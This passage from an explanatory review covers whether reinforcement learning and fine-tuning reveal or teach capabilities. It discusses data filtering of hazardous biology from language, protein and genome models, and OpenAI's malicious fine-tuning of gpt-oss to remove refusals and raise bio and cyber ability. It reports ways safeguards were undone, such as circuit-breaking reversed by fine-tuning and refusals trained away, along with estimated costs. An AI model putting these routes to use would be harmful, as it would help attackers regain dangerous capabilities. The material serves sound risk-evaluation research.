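| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

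On the first three benchmarks, the new method avoided the losses but added almost nothing. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30. The ordinary method's loss of nearly ten points on OlympiadBench is some of the clearest recent evidence that reinforcement learning can shrink the set of problems a model can solve. For one model family on two mathematics benchmarks, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes most of its method's advantage to not losing problems that the base model could already solve.

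Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training. Its pass@1 on grade-school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also trained simple detectors to judge from the model's internal activity whether a line of reasoning contained a mistake. The detectors worked about equally well throughout, so the model's internal representation of mistakes had not noticeably improved. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training only made existing skill more dependable, but pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. The high starting figure supports their conclusion, while the increase is, if anything, slight evidence against it. The 3-point gain in pass@1 also left little change for the detectors to find.

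All of these models were pretrained on more text than anyone can fully inspect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories. Each story used in pretraining took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses did not count.

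Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on stories of the length the models had already practised. It only made them more reliable on a single attempt. Training on stories with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points and also improved it on stories with 15 to 20. Training directly on much longer stories didn't have this effect, because the models solved too few of them to learn from.

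This result explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, so there may be little left to discover. On less familiar tasks of the right difficulty, a model can build on each success to solve harder problems, and eventually do things it could not do at the start. How much a model a thousand times larger can gain this way is an open question.

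The models still needed some starting point. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much pretraining data came from a second story setting, always with only the simplest two-operation problems. With none, or with 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' arithmetic over to that setting. With 1%, it carried over even to stories with 20 operations. (One percent of their pretraining data would still be about 100 million tokens.)

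### New combinations of old skills

A model can almost always fail a long task even when it can already do each step some of the time. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate on each of 20 steps from 50% to 95%, its chance of completing the whole task rises from about one in a million to 36%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that practice on solvable sub-tasks can build chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

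Whether models learn to combine skills in this way depends heavily on the tasks they are trained on. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same for operations on data structures, but also that training on the combined tasks helped.

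Reinforcement learning on a task that combines several skills works only if the model sometimes succeeds at it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had the separate skills but had seen no such examples didn't improve at all. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four text operations in a row. Reinforcement learning alone never got them above 3%. Worked examples of combined operations brought them to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then took them to about 50%.

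*Select and Improve* acknowledges earlier work in which models learned to combine skills without seeing examples of the combination. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model first learned the component skills from examples, then practised combining them through reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on a test where memorised patterns were little help, compared with 10.5% for a model trained only on examples of the combined task.

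*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the most striking gain. A model learned to write simulations of objects in moving or rotating boxes, and its success rate on combinations absent from its training rose from almost zero to 60–70%. Code may be a favourable case, since a programmer can often join two working modules without a new idea. The model stayed near zero on problems that called for a qualitatively different approach, and *OMEGA* found the same in most of its mathematical tests.

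*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyzes reinforcement learning mathematically in a simplified setting, where training succeeds if the base model already chooses the right step often enough. Otherwise, training may reinforce a bad method that sometimes happens to give the right answer.

Agents, models that use tools over several rounds, might gain more because what they find in one round determines what they can do in the next. For example, an agent has to find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool on 100 questions of this type, allowing 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The base model solved 77 questions at least once. After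 reinforcement learning, it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. The base model did slightly better on a single attempt, but the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts, the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues had found.

The numbers are too small to support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning enlarged what the agent could do. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the observed five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three, which shows how much the set of solved problems varies anyway. The mechanism they describe is also reweighting, since the trained agent searched for much the same things and made better use of what it found. Small improvements in reliability would add up far more in real agent tasks, which can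 run to hundreds of steps, than they can in two searches.

### What a stronger model's demonstrations add

Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled Qwen model, meaning one trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It stayed clearly ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both had, whereas the version trained by reinforcement learning did not.

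Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in that the model has to find the solution itself. Suppose the base model would write a solution once in a billion attempts because it contains three unexpected steps, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In reinforcement learning, the model will almost certainly never write it, so there is nothing to reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the solution is already in the training data. The loss on it is about 30 bits, nearly all from those three steps, so the training signal is strongest there. If training raises the probability of each step to 50%, the model will write the full solution about one time in eight, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

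*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies this two-stage approach. Its method uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the model's limit, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Because the teacher contributed information, these gains don't show that the models could have achieved them through their own attempts.

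Demonstrations can also narrow what a model does. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of their agent on example searches for the same 200 training problems they had used for reinforcement learning. They built these examples from the dataset's annotations, without using a stronger model. The copy solved 73 of the 100 two-step questions, four fewer than the base model. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried an average of about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 before training.

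An improvement after distillation also doesn't prove that the teacher taught the model anything, since a single good demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model. To tell whether the teacher taught a new skill or unlocked an existing one, researchers would have to give the original model many attempts at the same problems. If it never solves problems that the distilled model often solves, the teacher probably supplied something that was missing.

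## If hazardous knowledge was kept out of training, can fine-tuning put it in?

Researchers know that a password-locked model already has the capability they are testing for. Filtered models are the cleanest test of whether fine-tuning can teach a new one, because their developers leave documents about a hazardous subject out of the pretraining data. Most of the knowledge a filtered model later shows about that subject therefore has to come from fine-tuning.

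The best experiments pretrain two models of the same size in the same way, one on filtered data and one on all the data. Comparing them shows how much knowledge the filter kept out, and researchers can say the filtered model has recovered that knowledge once it does as well as the unfiltered one. Without the unfiltered model, a low score could also mean that this kind of model is bad at the subject.

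Such experiments are rare because they require pretraining every model from scratch. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the best-known one, told Fortune (2025) that most academic and nonprofit groups can't afford the work, and that the companies that can afford it reveal little about their pretraining.

### How filtering works and what gets past it

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data in two stages. They first searched every document for terms from a list of hazardous-biology vocabulary. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small language model trained to recognise hazardous content then picked out which of the flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped this second stage and removed every flagged document, including a lot of harmless biology. Filtering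 took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

No filter of this kind catches everything. If a dataset has 500 million documents and one in 10,000 is hazardous, a filter that catches 99% of the 50,000 hazardous documents still lets 500 through. In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a model learned new facts completely after at most 50 exposures, so a model might still learn a fact that appears in many of those 500 documents.

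Hazardous passages also appear in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in the English web pages OpenAI trained it on. They therefore compared removing whole documents with removing only the unwanted words. Their models were too small to show much hazardous capability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless substitute while keeping the rest of biology.

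After document filtering, the largest model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Such a model may still know a fair amount of medicine, so document filtering can leave a lot for fine-tuning to reveal. After word-by-word filtering, the largest model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew with model size.

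Even a perfect filter can't stop a model from inferring some of what was filtered out. A model trained on a wide range of text about cells, genes and the immune system has much of what it needs to guess the answers to some questions about viruses. Such answers are latent in the model even though they were never in its training data.

Filtering sometimes reduces hazardous knowledge only slightly. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Without filtering, the model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, and the filter removed a third of that advantage. The team left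 testing the filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

The team also had trouble telling which filter was best. The classifier that best recognised AI-written hazardous documents was no help on real ones. When the team added it as a second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered one. OpenAI also reduced the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the model's biology performance was "not off trend".

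### A language model that resisted retraining

O'Brien and co-workers, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, but someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the original test. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model.

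Circuit-breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity, initially suppressed hazardous knowledge about as well as filtering the training data did. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on general text unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The text could not have taught the models about biological threats, so fine-tuning must have revealed knowledge that the circuit-broken models already had.

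Fine-tuning on text about hazardous biology was a harder test. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the comparison safeguards withstood. Rathi and Radford also report a tenfold advantage over a leading unlearning method in their medical experiment.

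Stephen Casper, one of the lead authors, went further in a University of Oxford announcement (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is too strong. According to the paper, 10,000 steps is not very much, and anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the same result as a recovery, in which up to 10,000 steps restored the lost performance. They put the computing cost of one such run at about $50.

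Computing power was not the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get. They note that the harmless substitute they used, including its test questions, reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce. Dangerous text, they add, would take more expertise to write. How good the text has to be for the training to work is an open question.

An attacker may not need to put the knowledge into the weights at all. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular scientific abstract at hand. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. They could understand the subject when they read about it, and what they lacked was the stored facts. Circuit-breaking did stop models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. (A person who has found the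 right abstract could also just read it, so the model adds less here than the scores suggest.)

These results apply to facts. Filtering out toxic writing has worked less well, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be rude or obliging without precise knowledge, whereas a technical fact comes from a few documents. They tested only one model size and one subject, and their models were weaker than others of the same size.

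### Protein models that recovered completely

Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere, ran the same kind of experiment on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. These models learn by filling in hidden letters, much as a language model learns to predict words. Biologists use them to estimate, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein.

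The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, an open-weight model family. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data with some or all viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any non-viral proteins that closely resembled them, nearly 5% in total.

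They measured three things: how well a model filled in hidden letters, how well its ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, and how well its internal activity predicted which distant parts of a folded protein touch. The table gives the first two for a filter that removed all viral proteins but not their lookalikes. Its last column gives the approximate computing cost of restoring letter prediction after the broadest filter, for the group of viruses that took longest. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the mutations exactly as the laboratory did, and 0 that there was no relationship.)

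| Model size | Extra loss on viral proteins, bits per letter | Change in correlation for viral mutations | Cost of full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | +0.001 | under $1 |
| 35 million | 0.03 | −0.002 | under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.11 | −0.019 | about $1 |
| 650 million | 0.18 | −0.068 | about $14 |
| 3 billion | 0.25 | −0.124 | $47–79 |

Filtering mainly hurt performance on viral proteins, and loss on other proteins stayed within about 0.01 bits of the unfiltered models' at every size. The harm was greater in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved on viral proteins faster than the filtered ones as size increased. On the mutation test, only the changes at the two largest sizes were statistically significant. The pattern was similar on the third measure, where the largest model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on others.

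The damage was less widespread than these averages suggest. In the largest model, about 78% of the extra loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered model also predicted best. Filtering made almost no difference to the mutation test on several other families, which the model would have learned little about anyway.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins brought average performance on letters and mutations up to the unfiltered twin's level at every model size, for less than $80. Larger models learned more from each step but started further below their unfiltered twins, so they needed more data and more computing power. The longest fine-tuning runs used about 0.4% as many letters as pretraining did.

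An average can hide failures on particular proteins. On individual mutation tests, the fine-tuned models sometimes still trailed their twins, by up to 0.136 in correlation. That gap exceeds the largest model's average loss of 0.124, so accepting it as recovery on a particular test would be a loose standard. The models also got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that decline was less than a tenth of the gap that fine-tuning closed.

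The main finding looks solid, since it held at five model sizes and on two quite different measures. But the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and ESM-2 is weak on viruses compared with other protein models. None of their tests measures how much a model could help someone cause harm.

### Genome models without an unfiltered twin

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. Two groups have fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version to test how well this exclusion holds up. Neither group had an Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data for comparison, so they could show that fine-tuning improved the model but not how much of the filter's effect it undid.

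*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned one copy of a genome language model on a small set of genomes from harmful human viruses, and a control copy on genomes from viruses that infect only bacteria. It then measured each copy's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each position. DNA has four letters, so a model with no information about the sequence would score about 4.

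| Version of Evo 2 | Genomes used to fine-tune the first copy | 12 unseen human viruses |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Control fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The released model's predictions were barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning greatly improved its predictions of the genomes it trained on but did little for the others. The gain over the control was about 0.79 bits per letter on familiar genomes and a statistically insignificant 0.07 on unseen ones. Most of what the model learned seems to have been specific to the training genomes or their close relatives.

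The researchers also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies. None of the versions had trained on that virus. The copy fine-tuned on human viruses ranked an escape mutation above a harmless one 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The released model and the control did no better than guessing. So the fine-tuning taught the model something that carried over to a new virus, though an existing specialised tool did better, at about 80%.

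Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured how far such learning generalizes by fine-tuning Evo 2 on groups of related viruses and testing it on one they had held out. When the held-out virus was a different species of the same genus, the model predicted it as well as harmless DNA from its pretraining after less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip. When they held out a whole genus, much longer training lowered perplexity by about 20% in one family, which was still short of that level, and made no significant difference in another. Filtering out one species while leaving its relatives in the training data therefore protects very little.

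Fine-tuning raised the average correlation between Evo 2's predictions about mutations and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164. Wei and colleagues then did about as well as an unfiltered protein model without changing Evo 2. They used a linear probe, a simple statistical formula that predicts a measurement from Evo 2's internal activity. In their blog post about the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson say that some of the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone".

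The probe result is weaker evidence for that than it seems. A probe has to be fitted to examples with known answers, and here those examples came from the same sets of laboratory measurements as the test. The probe could have learned which positions in those proteins are sensitive, using Evo 2 mainly as a way to describe DNA. It would be fairer to fit the probe on some viruses and test it on others, and to run the same probe on a model with random weights. According to the blog post, correlations of about 0.2 are also far too low for reliable misuse.

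### Why specialised models may be easier to teach

The protein models recovered fully, while the filtered language models at least resisted fine-tuning for a long time. Computing cost doesn't explain the difference, since the most expensive protein recovery and one of the long language-model runs each cost less than $100.

The kind of data needed probably matters more. Researchers have spent decades collecting protein and DNA sequences in standard public formats, and a biological model can train on them as they are. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimates. A language model needs good explanatory text, which someone has to find or write and then check for accuracy.

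The training task is also closer to the test for protein models than for language models. A protein model is trained to fill in hidden letters and then tested on filling in more of them, and its predictions about mutations come directly from the same probabilities. A language model trained on papers about a subject has to correctly answer questions worded quite differently, which is more like using a fact than reciting it.

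Viral proteins also follow many of the same chemical rules as other proteins, so a filtered protein model starts with much of what it needs to model them. When Maiwald and colleagues scaled models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much on viral mutations as unfiltered models did, though the margin of error is wide (13% to 60%). A language model can similarly reason from general biology, but it can't deduce an arbitrary experimental result that it was never given.

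Size is a less certain explanation. Smaller models cost less to train, but among the protein models the smallest also had the least to recover. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. A 20-fold increase in parameters, from 150 million to 3 billion, raised the cost by a factor of about 30 to 80.

### Was the recovered knowledge already there?

One objection is that fast recovery shows the filter failed. If the model had already learned most of the necessary information from stray documents or related subjects, fine-tuning may only have combined it, and the experiment would be another case of revealing latent capability.

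One control is to fine-tune the filtered model only on permitted data. If its score on the hazardous subject rises, the removed material can't be the cause. Fine-tuning the filtered language models on general text didn't raise their scores on the hazardous subject. The result for proteins was mixed. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral mutations, and its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to its unfiltered counterpart.

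But the twin also improved with that training. The researchers' figures imply that the filtered model started about 0.116 behind the twin, and it was still 0.091 behind after both had received the training. The gap specific to viruses therefore shrank by only about a fifth, and most of the 63% came from general practice at predicting mutations. When the researchers first trained the filtered model on the removed viral proteins and then gave it the same practice, it finished within 0.003 of the twin, so those proteins did supply something that the permitted data could not.

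General text is a weaker control for a language model than non-viral proteins are for a protein model, because it is further from the hazardous subject. Harmless biology would be better. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents containing deliberately false claims about biological threats, hoping to make the models harder to retrain, but test scores often rose. False claims shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models more attentive to biology and better at exploiting clues in the questions. An experimenter who saw the same rise after using accurate documents would have attributed it to new knowledge.

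Another useful control is to hold part of the removed material out of fine-tuning. If a model fine-tuned on some of it also improves on the rest, either the parts overlap or the model already had some of the knowledge. The protein experiments showed little sign of such spread. Removing some viral families mainly hurt predictions for those families, which suggests that the models learn each one largely from its own data. Leaving retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data also didn't make the other families harder to recover. But for human viruses, the researchers left retroviruses out of the letter-prediction test too, so that result doesn't show whether a withheld family would recover without fine-tuning on it.

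For language models, it would be more informative to run Deeb and Roger's unlearning test on a filtered model, using facts missing from its pretraining data. An unlearned model usually recovers most of the held-out facts, but a well-filtered model should do no better on them than an unfiltered model does on newly invented facts.

Researchers could also vary how strict the filter is and measure how long fine-tuning takes to recover the hazardous capability each time. If recovery were much slower when the filter also removed stray passages and closely related material, that would mean some of the capability recovered under the looser filter was already latent in the model.

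## What did OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss reveal, and what did it teach?

OpenAI ran its malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model's original weights in August 2025. The model has about 117 billion parameters, far more than the filtered language models that researchers had built for their experiments, and OpenAI had already used a great deal of reinforcement learning to teach it to reason and use tools. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes their attempt to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned versions scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on most of the company's own tests.

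The researchers wanted to estimate the worst an attacker could do with gpt-oss, so they didn't set out to separate revealing latent capability from teaching new capability. But they also tested a version trained only to stop refusing, which lets us attribute much of the improvement to one or the other.

### The assumed attacker

The researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

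That budget is large compared with the cost of the model itself. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If an hour rents for $2, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The main obstacles to the imagined attacker starting from scratch must therefore be the expertise, the data and the cost of failed attempts. The same attacker could afford continued pretraining on a huge scale, since $1 million would buy about a quarter of the computing used in the original run. OpenAI didn't try that. It mostly gave the model further reinforcement learning, using the software it uses for its own reasoning models.

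OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, also covers AI systems that speed up AI research. The researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would presumably be below High too.

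The biology comparison also included three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers didn't fine-tune these or give them the same tools, so their scores understate what an attacker could get out of them. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss beats one of them, the fine-tuning and tools may be the reason. A tie is more convincing, because the other model reached the same score without that help.

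### Biology

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general capabilities. For the biology version, they also trained it to browse the web and gave it practice on biology questions. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at that task.

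The table shows the results on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The 80th-percentile expert did better than 80% of the experts tested.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | 1 point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
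| Mistakes in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median), 54% (a stricter baseline) | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is best treated as a tie. In OpenAI's model card, which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 still scores highest on that test.

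Scores changed most on the long written answers. The released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned one beat the expert baseline. But once the versions without biology training stopped refusing, they could also give substantive answers about every stage of creating a threat. Removing refusals therefore revealed most of what the test measures, much as it did for the invented Model A.

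On the other three tests, even the released model seldom refused, so any improvement there must have come mostly from browsing and the biology practice. The researchers attribute most of the overall gain in biology to refusal removal and browsing, so anything the model learned about biology itself would account for a fairly small part.

Browsing is hard to classify as revealing or teaching, because when a model looks up an answer, the fact was not in its weights beforehand and need not be there afterwards. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use a browser before release, so making it better at searching mostly counts as revealing, in the sense of getting more out of an existing skill. Leaving documents out of pretraining gives little protection if the model can find the same facts online, and any other model that searches well could find them too.

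Testing the same model with and without a browser shows what the browser adds. It is harder to tell what the biology practice added, because the researchers mixed it with the browsing exercises in a single training run. Training another copy to browse on unrelated subjects would have separated the two effects. If that copy had improved as much on the biology tests, the gain would have come from better searching.

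Of the four tests, ProtocolQA is the most informative about whether fine-tuning taught the model something new. In each question, the model is given a published protocol containing a serious mistake, along with the failed result, and has to say how to fix the procedure. The model never refused these questions, could search the web (apart from pages likely to contain the answers), and had practised a similar task, but it still scored below the median expert. Refusals and unfamiliarity with the task therefore can't explain the shortfall. Either the model lacked the skill and the practice didn't teach it, or it had the skill and this training failed to bring it out. The score alone doesn't show which is true, but neither explanation suggests that a small amount of targeted practice is enough to match the median expert.

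TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that experts had carried out in their own labs and that can't be found online. Both the released and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the other open-weight models. Since the released model already had this lead, fine-tuning can't have created it. But the comparison with experts used only 52 questions. At a score of around 30%, the margin of error from the choice of questions alone would be about 12 points in either direction, so fine-tuning could have added a few points undetected.

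The researchers also asked the model the same question many times and took its most common answer. This didn't raise its score on the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, and they concluded that it doesn't elicit capability effectively. That conclusion applies only to voting. If a model picks the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting can't bring out a correct answer that the model gives rarely, although pass@k can detect that kind of latent capability.

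SecureBio helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In a broader assessment that included hands-on testing, SecureBio placed the model below o3 for reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI compared them itself and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* therefore concludes, in the abstract of its version for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, that the net new harm from the release is limited.

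### Cybersecurity

For the cybersecurity version, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. In each one, the model has to find hidden text, for example by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. The training set included high-school and university-level challenges, and the researchers kept the professional-level ones for testing. They also used five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model has to chain several steps into a complete attack.

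The fine-tuned model solved slightly more of the professional challenges than the original, a difference within the margin of error, and scored 3 percentage points below o3. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI's paper implies some success with hints, but its model card reports none.

The two main sources of the biology gain, removing refusals and browsing, were missing in the cybersecurity tests. The original gpt-oss never refused on these tests, and browsing rarely helped. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. That left practice in the subject itself, which produced almost no measurable gain.

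OpenAI's measure, pass@12, was also insensitive to improvement on challenges the model could already solve fairly often. If the model solves a challenge in 30% of its attempts, pass@12 is already about 99%, so doubling that success rate would barely change the score. Raising a success rate from 1% to 5%, however, would raise pass@12 from about 11% to 46%. The flat result is therefore stronger evidence that the model gained no new abilities than that it became no more reliable at what it could already do. A gain in reliability would be unsurprising, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems often improves reliability while leaving pass@k flat.

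The zero scores on the cyber ranges also need careful interpretation. Each model had 30 attempts at every scenario, and a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 30 about 55% of the time. Failing every attempt at all five scenarios makes it unlikely that a model had at least a 2% chance on each of them, but it doesn't rule out rare successes on one.

Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes in using its tools, overlooked hints, and gave up too early on approaches that were working. The researchers point out that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as a general agent, so it isn't surprising that hacking practice did little to fix these habits.

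But the same observation makes the low score less reassuring. A model that abandons a promising attack may have the technical knowledge it needs and fail to use it. Better general agent skills might reveal hacking ability that the hacking exercises left hidden. An attacker might not have to produce that improvement, because developers already train each new generation of models, for harmless reasons, to be better agents. OpenAI's experiment can't show how much ability is hidden, because nobody has a version of gpt-oss with the same cybersecurity knowledge and better agent skills.

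The researchers also tried other ways of raising the score. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions by an early version of o3 and, separately, had the model choose among several possible next steps before each action. No method added more than four percentage points. Fine-tuning on the solutions was the closest the study came to teaching by demonstration, which had worked well for mathematics when Yue and colleagues compared a distilled model with its base model. In that case, the teacher was much stronger than the student. The early o3 was probably only somewhat stronger than gpt-oss, and its solutions were for challenges below the professional level, so they may have contained little that gpt-oss couldn't already do.

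A real attacker could also simply keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, the researchers fitted a curve to the model's results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, attempts count as independent, as in the ordinary formula. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. The researchers estimate from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

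Someone who can make 367 attempts would say that gpt-oss already has much of this capability. Answers to hacking challenges can also be checked automatically, so finding the one success among hundreds of failures takes no extra work. The researchers think that so many attempts may be practical for a well-resourced attacker who uses private machines to search publicly available code for weaknesses. Hundreds of failed break-ins on a live system would probably attract attention. The estimate of 367 comes from extrapolating a fitted curve, and the true number could be much higher if the model never solves some of the hard challenges.

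### Did leaving out biology data make a difference?

OpenAI had limited what gpt-oss learned about biology by filtering hazardous documents out of the pretraining data, reusing its GPT-4o filters, and by roughly halving the data from several biology-related sources. If this left gaps, an attacker might fill them by training the model on the missing material.

To look for gaps, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general science and mathematics tests. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology because its biology data had not been halved like that of gpt-oss. After they removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training, the two models scored about the same. The researchers conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect, and cautiously suggest that an attacker may not get quick gains from giving gpt-oss more pretraining on biology.

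Later in the same paper, the researchers seem to suggest the opposite. They write in the limitations that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge about the world, and that further pretraining, such as on the documents they had filtered out, might produce gains that reinforcement learning did not.

The two statements concern different data, which makes them easier to reconcile. The comparison with o4-mini was about halving the biology sources, while the limitation is about hazardous documents that the filter removed altogether. OpenAI built that filter for an earlier model, so it may have used it on o4-mini's training data too. If so, the comparison couldn't have detected the filter's effect.

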